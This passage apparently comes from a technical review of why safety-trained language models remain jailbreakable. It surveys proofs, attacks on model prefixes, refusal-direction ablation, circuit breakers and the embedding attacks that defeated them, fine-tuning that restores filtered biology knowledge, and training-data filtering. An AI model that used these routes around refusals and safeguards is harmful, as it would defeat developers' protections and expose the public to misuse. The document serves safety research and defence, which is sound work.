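Here β and β′ are lower and upper limits on the average evidence per sentence, σ² limits how much that evidence varies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. In one of their measurements, β′/β was 1.5 and σ/β was 0.35. At δ = 0.1, a system prompt of ten sentences would add 15 + 3.5 + 1 = 19.5 sentences to the adversarial prompt. This is an upper bound, so a much shorter adversarial prompt might work.

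In a conversation, the model's polite replies become part of the text and favour P₊. The attacker must outweigh these too, so the total length of the attacker's messages grows in proportion to the length of the model's replies. A developer can also have the model write n answers and show only the best-scoring one, which adds (log n)/β sentences to the attacker's prompt. For n = 1,000 and β = 5, that is about 1.4 sentences, which is little protection for a thousandfold increase in the computation behind every answer.

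### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model that Meta released in 2023. Nobody knows how to extract a component such as P₋ from a real model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy of the chat model on statements that express a bad version of a trait, either agreeableness or opposition to immigration. They then prompted the original model with passages sampled from the stand-in.

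For agreeableness, the original model's behaviour turned bad after about three sentences, close to the length estimated by fitting the theory to the same model. The default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Sampled passages usually worked, as predicted by another theorem, which needs longer prompts but covers most passages from P₋ rather than just one. With β = 20, σ² = 50 and log 1/α = 20, that theorem would guarantee a 90% success rate for passages longer than five sentences.

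The parameters fit less well than the prompt length does. To estimate β, the researchers used the chat model as P₊ and found that its distance from the stand-in stayed at about 20 or more as the prompts grew. In the prompting test, the same chat model was the whole mixture, and its distance from the stand-in fell towards zero. These results cannot both be true of the same kind of prompt. The prompting test also gave a value of about 3 for (log 1/α)/β. If log 1/α is between 18 and 30, β is between 6 and 10, about a third to a half of the direct estimate.

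The behaviours were also very different from dangerous assistance, since a chatbot can sound disagreeable for a sentence without revealing knowledge it would otherwise withhold. The guarantee covers only the next sentence. Wolf and colleagues note that the unit could be a paragraph instead, but α and β would then have different values, which they did not measure. The test supports the mechanism in one early chat model, but it gives no reason to expect three sentences to be enough for a current one.

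The measured β was about five times smaller for the pre-trained model than for the chat model. Safety fine-tuning may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to recognise, so that each bad sentence in a prompt carries more evidence. For example, if a pre-trained model has α = 0.01 and β = 4, the guaranteed length at ε = 0.1 is 2.1 sentences. If fine-tuning raises log 1/α to 20 and β to 20, the length falls to 1.2. Wolf and colleagues only conjecture that fine-tuning has this effect. A shorter guaranteed length would not prove that the fine-tuned model is easier to attack, since the shortest prompt that works on either model could be shorter still.

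### Whether real models contain such a component

Wolf and colleagues prove a narrower result than their theorem's presentation suggests. They present it as covering any behaviour to which the model gives a finite probability, but a positive probability is not enough to make a model jailbreakable. The model's behaviour also has to depend on the context in a particular way. For example, a model might produce a harmful sentence with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever came before. If harmful sentences score −1 and all others +1, its average score is always 0.998. No prompt can make harmful text more likely, even though such text has a positive probability after every prompt. This model therefore cannot be a mixture that meets the theorem's conditions, because the theorem would then guarantee that some prompt misaligns it.

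Real language models adapt to their context. Wolf and colleagues argue that a mixture arises naturally because pre-training text comes from many sources, some of them toxic. Splitting the sources into two groups always gives two components. They also found that bad and good statements form separate clusters in the internal states of Llama models, but this shows only that the models distinguish the two kinds of text. The theorem also requires P₋ to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, including one in which a harmful request is firmly refused.

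Fine-tuning could break this condition. A developer can train the model to give good answers after long passages of bad text. If this works for all such passages, bad text in the prompt no longer leads to bad text in the answer, and the model has no component of the required kind. Experiments would have to test whether training on some passages carries over to all the others.

The constant β is an equally strong assumption, because it means evidence for P₋ builds up at a steady rate for as long as the prompt continues. Suppose the first bad sentence adds 5 to the log-odds and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total increase then never exceeds 10. With log 1/α = 20, the weight of P₋ stays below 0.005%, however long the prompt. Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds for some kinds of decline in β, though it then requires longer prompts. It fails when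 β declines as fast as in this example.

A later study provides some evidence on how behaviour changes with the number of examples in a prompt, though it does not test Behavior Expectation Bounds directly. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, modelled a language model as a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior probability for each of several behaviours and updates it with each example. In their formula, n examples multiply the odds of the behaviour they illustrate by

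(P⁺/P⁻)^(Kn)

where P⁺ is the probability that this behaviour gives to its own examples, P⁻ is the probability that the alternatives give to them, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from each one. The prior plays the part of α, and K·log(P⁺/P⁻) plays the part of β.

Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts full of harmful answers and on tests of undesirable personality traits. The instruction-tuned model had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour came back with enough examples. They concluded that this kind of training lowers the prior without making the behaviour harder to relearn from examples.

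Their experiments on toy models gave more complicated results. They trained small transformers on sequences from five random processes and then fine-tuned them to favour one. Modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and larger models needed more of it. Direct preference optimization changed more than the prior, lowering the probability that the models gave to typical sequences from every process, including the favoured one. So, at least in a toy model, preference training can damage what a model has learned about both disfavoured behaviour and behaviour that developers want to keep.

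The Bayesian formula did about as well as its rivals. Across seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, its average error was 16.3% of the mean probability, compared with 16.0% for a logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law. Arora and colleagues say they have not shown that language models are Bayesian learners. Their results show that enough examples could undo the training of a 2024 model, but not that P₋ exists as a separate component that every prompt leaves intact.

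### Counting harmful answers

Su and colleagues reason about the number of possible answers instead of using the mixture. They split a prompt into a concept, such as the thing a user wants to make, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. Each harmful concept has n possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the model's response to a prompt is a list of n probabilities that sum to one. All such lists form a geometric shape called a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three answers.

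Su and colleagues divide the simplex into a harmful zone, where the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p, and a safe zone. They expect p to be small, because an attacker can still succeed by making about 1/p attempts. They also assume the attacker can move the model's response a distance ε towards the harmful zone by changing the query. A model is out of the attacker's reach only if its response to the plain request lies in the safe zone, more than ε from the border.

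Their theorem is titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". It treats the trained model as a random draw from the models that training might have produced, and gives a lower bound on the probability that the attacker succeeds:

1 − γ_s·(1 − Φ(a_ε))

The term 1 − Φ(a_ε), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, limits the share of the simplex that is out of reach. This share shrinks as ε or the number of harmful answers grows. The factor γ_s (unrelated to the γ above) is the greatest concentration of trained models in that out-of-reach part, relative to an even spread over the whole simplex.

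Suppose the region out of reach is one millionth of the simplex. If training were equally likely to leave the model anywhere in the simplex, the attacker would succeed 99.9999% of the time. If models were up to 100,000 times as concentrated in the region as under an even spread, the theorem would still guarantee the attacker at least a 90% chance of success, but at a million times it would guarantee nothing.

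Safety training tries to concentrate models in that region. If it succeeded completely, every trained model would be out of reach. All the models would then fit into the small region, making γ_s so large that the bound would be zero or negative. The theorem therefore shows that training must be very selective to succeed if harmful answers far outnumber safe ones, but not that it must fail. Nobody has measured γ_s for a real model. The number of answers is also a poor guide to their probabilities, since a model can easily give one refusal more probability than a million harmful answers together.

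Another theorem in the same work bounds how far a pre-trained model departs from its training distribution on harmful prompts. The bound is the model's overall error divided by the share of harmful prompts in the training data. With Su and colleagues' figures of a billion parameters and ten billion distinct prompts, one part of this error is already about 0.22. They cite an estimate that 0.2% of Llama 2's training documents were harmful, which would put the bound above 100, although the distance can never exceed 1. They consider the estimate far too low, but the share would have to exceed 22% before the bound could fall below 1. Experience with base models is much better evidence than this theorem that they reproduce harmful text.

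Su and colleagues also propose a change to preference training. For harmful prompts, the penalty ties the model to the answers the reference model gives when the prompt includes an added sentence asking for a response in line with ethical guidelines, rather than to its answers to the original prompt. In the formula for the optimum, this replaces p₀(y) with a smaller number. If the added sentence cut the base probability in the earlier example from 0.001 to 0.00001, the final probability would fall from 2 in 10^12 to 2 in 10^14, which is still not zero.

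In tests over ten attacks and plain requests, the change lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on the HarmBench test set and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench. A score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. The model always generated its most probable next token, so an attack succeeded only when it made harmful text the most probable continuation at each step. The tests therefore did not measure harmful answers that remained possible but had only a tiny probability.

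### Exact safety and exact helpfulness

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the cause of jailbreaks in how a network responds to small changes in its input. They start from the embeddings of a harmful prompt that the model refuses. Some small changes to these embeddings alter the model's assessment of how harmful the request is. Others move the model from refusing towards answering without changing that assessment, and Chen and colleagues call these refusal-escape directions. An ideally safe model would have none, because its refusal would depend only on the harmfulness of the request.

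Their theorem concerns a model with no such directions anywhere in a region of harmful inputs. They argue that in this region the attention layers and the other main layers would have to cancel the effects of other parts of the network, and that this fixes exactly what those layers compute. The same layers also have to produce the right behaviour in a region of harmless inputs. If that requires a different function, no setting of the weights can satisfy both requirements.

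Like the injectivity proof, this one relies on real-analytic functions. If two of them agree on any open region, they agree everywhere on the connected region where both are defined. For example, an analytic function that equals x² between 0 and 1 must equal x² everywhere, so it cannot equal x³ between 2 and 3. Removing every refusal-escape direction from the harmful region therefore also determines how the layers behave in the harmless region.

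The result depends on the word "exactly". The function 1/(1 + e^(−50x)) is analytic, so it cannot be exactly 0 for all x below −1 and exactly 1 for all x above 1, but it comes within 2 × 10^−22 of those values. The same reasoning would rule out a model that answers in French with probability exactly 1 in one region and exactly 0 in another, yet models can still switch languages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a practical defence may only need to weaken refusal-escape directions enough, and that they have not proved that the two requirements differ for any actual model. To show a real conflict between safety and usefulness, they would have to show that even approximate safety reduces usefulness.

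The theorem also applies only within a single region where the network's calculations vary smoothly. Some models send different inputs to different groups of layers, and the theorem does not cover a harmful region and a harmless region whose inputs go to different groups. It also concerns changes to embeddings, so the gap between embeddings and typed prompts affects it as well.

Chen and colleagues studied five open models and five kinds of attack, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. They moved gradually in embedding space from the refused prompt to the jailbreak. A substantial fraction of the attacks had succeeded by the halfway point, many within the first 5% of the path. Nearly all of the local shift towards answering lay along their estimate of the refusal-escape direction.

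That last result is partly due to how they made the estimate. They measured harmfulness by the original prompt's effect on refusal and set this measure to zero at the positions where the jailbreak adds tokens, so any effect of the added tokens automatically counted as refusal escape. They also did not study failed attacks or harmless rewordings, which they list as future work. Without these comparisons, the experiments describe how successful jailbreaks move through the model, but they cannot show that removing these directions would stop the attacks.

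### What it would take to remove an answer

Whether the optimum keeps an answer possible depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose the KL divergence gives way to a squared penalty:

(λ/2)·Σ (p(y) − p₀(y))²/p₀(y)

The penalty for removing the last trace of probability is then finite. The best probability is p₀(y)·(1 + (r(y) − c)/λ) when this is positive and zero otherwise, where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, the harmful answer has a reward of −20λ and c is close to zero, so the bracket is negative and the answer's probability is exactly zero. A reward slightly below −λ would have been enough.

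This would change the target of training, but the softmax would still keep the probability above zero. Direct preference optimization already behaves similarly on a limited set of examples. If one answer always loses the comparison, widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is best. But training stops after a finite number of steps, so the gap stays finite. Making the probability exactly zero requires something outside the softmax, such as constrained decoding or an output filter.

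An exact zero on one prompt would give little protection, since the attacker can choose another. A more useful target would be a limit on how far any prompt can raise the probability of a harmful sentence, as in the model where that probability is always 0.001. In terms of Behavior Expectation Bounds, this means reducing the evidence that bad text in a prompt provides, not just making α smaller. The drawback is that users want models to pick up a task or a style from examples. Wolf and colleagues favour methods that control the model's internal states while it runs, but their theorems concern only fixed weights and text prompts, so they do not cover these methods.

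Developers can also change p₀, the starting point of the calculation. If the base model never learned a dangerous procedure, its probability of writing a correct version is close to the probability of guessing every detail, and only a prompt that supplies the missing details can raise it much.

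## Experiments on the weights: trained refusal and removed knowledge

The proofs do not show how much safety fine-tuning reduces the probability of a harmful answer, or which part of the answer accounts for the reduction. Researchers who have the weights can measure this by comparing a base model with its safety-trained version, or by editing the trained version and observing which behaviour returns.

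### A change to the opening of the answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared a base model with its safety-trained version one token at a time. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At every position in these answers, they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, given the request and the answer so far. A large divergence means that fine-tuning changed what the model would write at that point.

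For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the safety-trained model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

A model can pass an ordinary test after only a shallow change. In the worked example from the start of this report, the compliant opening had a probability of 0.25%. If the rest of the harmful answer follows that opening 60% of the time, the whole answer has a probability of 0.15%, so a tester who sends the plain request will hardly ever see it. But an attacker who gets the model past the opening will get the rest of the answer 60% of the time.

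Qi and colleagues tested this by fixing the start of the model's answer. This requires access to the weights or a service that lets users write the beginning of the reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when the first five tokens were fixed to harmful text, and in 57.0% when the first 40 were. GPT-4 judged the answers.

They also ran the test in reverse, by starting a base model's answer with a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully with no forced opening, 16.4% when its answer had to begin with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help, and a base model learns this pattern in pre-training. Safety fine-tuning can therefore get most of its effect by making a few stock openings likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on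 96.1% of the harmful requests.

The usual training methods don't push the change any deeper into the answer. People who write example answers don't start with part of a bomb recipe and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers that the model itself produces. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, almost no harmful openings remain for training to correct.

Later tokens in any answer are easier to predict, which weakens the divergence measurement. Two models may agree on those tokens because the preceding text leaves few likely continuations, whatever their training did. The experiment with fixed openings is better evidence because it counts harmful answers directly, but it covers small models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since had time to respond.

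Further training can also undo shallow changes quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of the answer.

### Training past the opening

Qi and colleagues first tried training the model to recover after starting a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples in which the answer begins with harmful text and then switches to a refusal. In half of the training draws, the answer was a refusal from the start, and in the other half, 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text came before the refusal. They also trained on ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its general abilities.

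| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

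The tests with fixed openings closely resemble the recovery examples, so the model's success on them is the least surprising result. The suffix attack uses the model's weights to search for a string that makes an affirmative opening likely, and it still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests. General ability declined only slightly. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed. Neither benchmark measures false refusals. The recovery-trained model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

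Preference training can reach deeper into the answer too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimization with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. On all three models tested, the staged version suppressed the unsafe text about three times as strongly over the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0 with the staged version, compared with 3.3 with the standard one. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found therefore results from how models are trained, and developers can reduce it without changing the network's design.

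The second remedy in Qi and colleagues' work protects the opening during later fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing up the probability of each token in the training answers. Their modified loss multiplies the push on token t by

w_t = 2 / (1 + exp(β_t · d_t))

where d_t is how far the logarithm of the token's probability has already risen above its value in the safety-trained model. The constant β_t sets how quickly the push fades. They used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of a token about 7.4-fold, so that d_t is 2. If it is the third token, the push has shrunk to 3.6% of its original strength. If it is the thirtieth, 90% remains.

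Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the modified one. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The modified loss also helped when customers fine-tuned the model for harmless purposes. Training the Llama model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% with the ordinary loss, but only to 3.2% with the modified one, and the summaries were almost as good. The modified loss reduced performance more on school mathematics, where the model solved 37.4% of the problems instead of 41.7%.

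This remedy works only when the developer runs the fine-tuning, as OpenAI does when customers upload their own examples, because people who have the weights can choose their own loss function.

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and developers can train this text too. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers teach the model to use the intermediate text to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and apply them to the request. The refusal then depends more on what the model has written about the particular request and less on a stock opening, which should help with harmless requests that look suspicious. However, the refusal is still a learned tendency, and the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Someone who runs the weights can write the start of the reasoning as easily as the start of the answer.

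### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the internal states of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average internal state on 128 harmful instructions with the average on 128 harmless ones, and selected one direction along which the two differed. Erasing this direction from the model's internal states stopped it from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

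They then built the erasure into the weights, a white-box attack that needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. On 159 harmful requests, it succeeded 79.2% of the time against Qwen 7B. Against Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the developer's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt, so 79.9% is the relevant figure for Llama-2 7B.

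The edit adds no information about weapons or fraud, so the model must have learned whatever it writes on those subjects in earlier training. This is fairly direct evidence that safety fine-tuning left the knowledge in place. The experiment does not establish how useful the answers were, because a classifier checked them for harmful content, and a model can write some harmful content, such as a defamatory article, without special knowledge.

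According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later showed that families of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found internal signs of harmfulness in the middle of harmful answers. These signs became easier to read as the answer grew longer, provided the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn and read the internal state there. Developers can use such signals as filters, but the signals alone do not make a model stop writing.

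In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) grouped refusals by reason. Their 11 sets of prompts included harmful requests, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot perform and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions for these sets were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Some pairs were close to 0.

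Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. A developer who used any of these directions to strengthen refusal would therefore also get more false refusals.

Erasing was more selective. With the direction for safety refusals erased, the models rarely refused harmful requests but still declined about 30 to 50% of the prompts that were unanswerable for other reasons. Erasing a direction made from all 11 sets removed most refusals of every kind. The later work therefore corrects the view that refusal has a single mechanism, but a single edit still disables the refusals that matter for misuse. Mishra and colleagues proved that no typed prompt exactly reproduces the edited states, so the ease of the edit doesn't measure how easily a prompt can jailbreak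 a model.

### Circuit breakers

If refusal is a thin layer over intact knowledge, developers could train against the internal states that produce harmful answers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called representation rerouting. On harmful text, training pushes the model's internal states away from those of the original model until the two are perpendicular. On harmless text, it penalises any distance between them. The loss at first consists entirely of the harmful-text term, and by the end of training the two terms have equal weight. A model trained this way should produce nonsense if it starts on a harmful answer.

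Zou and colleagues removed harmful requests from the training data and kept only the harmful answers, because the requests trigger the internal states of a refusal in a safety-trained model. To limit false refusals, they added XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to the harmless set.

| Model | Average success, nine attacks and plain requests | Start of answer fixed | Embedding attack | MT-Bench |
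|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 | 76.7% | 95.0% | 92.1% | 7.60 |
| The same with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 4.9% | 15.7% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.1% | 84.9% | 80.4% | 8.05 |
| The same with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% | 8.00 |

MT-Bench scores the quality of conversation out of ten. A Mistral model trained against one particular attack scored 6.00, and the attacks still succeeded against it 31.7% of the time on average. Circuit breakers appeared to give more protection with almost no loss of conversation quality, but MT-Bench uses ordinary tasks, so it would not detect an increase in refusals of harmless requests that look suspicious.

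Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the embedding attack, in which the attacker sets the input vectors directly. Schwinn and Geisler doubted the reported figures because such unrestricted attacks normally succeed every time against image classifiers. By changing the search method and starting point, they raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on the Mistral model and from 9.6% to 51.7% on the Llama model. When they also generated 20 answers per request during the search and counted a success if any was harmful, the rate was 100% on both.

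Part of the rise comes from this more generous way of counting, but it is a fair measure for an attacker who has the weights and can generate as many answers as they like. Schwinn and Geisler point out that the attack is unrealistically strong against a model behind a service, and that it also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. They also mention early reports that handwritten prompts could get past circuit breakers. Most of the table's figures still hold, but the original ones for the hardest attack reflected a weak search.

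Zou and colleagues claimed that circuit breakers remove a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs". In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that claim more directly than any jailbreak could. They put circuit breakers on a model that had learned biology relevant to weapons, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles with no special connection to the subject. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, and the model answered questions about that biology again.

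O'Brien and colleagues gave the same training to models that had never learned the material, and those models' scores did not improve. So the articles had not taught the answers to the model with circuit breakers, and the knowledge must have survived in its weights.

### Keeping the knowledge out

The models in that comparison lacked the knowledge because O'Brien and colleagues had removed it from the pre-training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the full data. For the others, they first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on dual-use biology. This flagged about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked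 the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested for harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects such as how viruses change when they spread through the air. Always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, so they kept only 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. On another 1,076 questions, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

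The filtered models did no better than chance on the separately rated answers. On the multiple-choice questions they scored below the unfiltered model, but the unfiltered model with circuit breakers scored lower still. The filtered models showed no visible loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues warn that discarding so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

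They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the biology papers for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. The fine-tuning largely failed to restore it, whereas earlier safeguards applied after pre-training had typically stopped working within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little money. They expect the shortage of good data to be a greater obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. How much this shortage deters an attacker depends on how much dangerous material is already published. Testing a model with attacks like theirs can only show that it resists the ones tried so far.

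O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false facts by having a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors and training on the results. This added no convincing protection and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that resembled real biology helped the models guess.

Many developers already filter their training data to some extent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none published enough detail to judge how well the filtering works. Developers of biological models rely heavily on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of the genome model Evo 2 leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Researchers have since improved some of the model's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing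 genomes. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they can't tell how effective the filter was.

### How much text brings the knowledge back

Two studies from 2026 measured how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Both used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing either single tokens or whole documents from the training data. They were concerned about fragments because GPT-2 was trained on English pages but learned some French from phrases scattered among them. The largest models trained without medical tokens had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed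 instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations, while their scores outside biology and medicine did not fall.

Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere, so removing knowledge of a subject need not stop a model from recognising and refusing it. The model filtered by document did badly and refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models were also worse at telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease, so these results don't help a developer who wants fine distinctions within a forbidden subject.

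*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. For unlearning, it uses RMU, a common method and a forerunner of circuit breakers. RMU pushes the model's internal states on the unwanted subject towards a random vector and holds them steady on everything else. The paper also tests its own method, which filters the documents and then, after every 50 steps of ordinary pre-training, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text.

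An attacker then fine-tuned each model on PubMed medical articles until the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The last column of the table shows the damage to neighbouring knowledge, measured before the attack as the rise in loss on biology questions relative to the unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113M-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1.03B-parameter model | Damage to biology, 1.03B-parameter model |
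|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | +1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | +0.59 |

Unlearning added little to filtering. RMU did worse than filtering when Rathi and Radford applied it to a model that had learned medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attacker needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as after token removal. Suppression during pre-training did much better in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, and its lead grew with model size. But on actual medical questions, its advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their longest attacks.

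The document-filtering figure of 100,000 tokens is hard to compare with O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million, about 3,000 times as many, because the two tests set the attacker very different tasks. The PubMed test compares the filtered model with an unfiltered model that has had no extra training on PubMed, so the filtered model can catch up partly by learning how medical articles are worded, without recovering many facts. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. Their model was also nearly seven times as large, and their attack had a different target. A low token count on the PubMed test therefore doesn't mean that the attacker has recovered most of the missing medical knowledge. Questions about facts are a better measure of the potential for misuse, and a test of whether someone can complete a dangerous task with the model's help would be better still.

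All of these models are small by current standards, and none could have given serious help with a weapon even without filtering. A larger model might work out a missing fact from the harmless science that the filter left in. Filtering had a greater effect on the larger models in Rathi and Radford's series, which is encouraging, but the series compares losses on text and stops at 1.8 billion parameters.

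### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Answering them required either expert knowledge or the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, because they interfere with the use of the subject matter wherever it comes from. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

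The missing facts could also come from a search engine connected to the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can run the search gains little from the model. Their test is consistent with this, because anyone who had the abstract could easily answer its questions. Real documents rarely give answers so directly, and a novice with a stack of papers may be unable to tell which steps matter. A model that was not trained on the subject but interprets text well might still help that novice, a case their experiment did not test.

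The same weakness can be useful to a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. Everyone else would get a model without that knowledge.

Filtering does not change the network's expressive capacity. The filtered models still assign a nonzero probability to correct instructions for a weapon, but they have to guess the details they never learned. Suppose a procedure depends on 20 details, each with four plausible options. A model that has to guess them all would get every one right about once in 10^12 attempts, whereas a model that learned the procedure may write it correctly most of the time once it starts.

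Sampling more answers doesn't help the attacker either if the model is guessing. When a model refuses 99.75% of the time, the attacker can keep sampling until it answers, and can easily recognise the answer because it isn't a refusal. When a model guesses, every answer looks like instructions, and the attacker can't pick out the correct one without already having the knowledge they wanted from the model. The surjectivity theorem holds for both models, but a novice can learn something new only from the one that refuses.

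That difference matters only when an output is harmful because it contains hard-to-find facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models, and prompts with a few examples could still elicit harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, whereas insults, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, require no precise knowledge. A model that writes fluent English can write a threat or a fraudulent email using what it learned from harmless text, so a developer who wants to prevent that has to rely on trained refusal or filters around the model.

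## Jailbreak tests on safety-trained models

Developers who rely on trained refusal need to know how hard it is to bypass. Attack success rates are meant to measure this, but the same attack can appear to work nearly always or hardly ever, depending on how researchers set up the test.

### How test design changes the success rate

In *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), attack success rates varied with the choice of requests and the attacker's access. One attack on OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded on 69% of 32 requests adapted from developers' own safety tests, and on 86% of 317 requests that GPT-4 had generated. Another attack, a role-play text, never worked as an ordinary message, but it worked on 53% of the 32 requests when the attacker put it in the system prompt, which a chatbot's users normally can't change.

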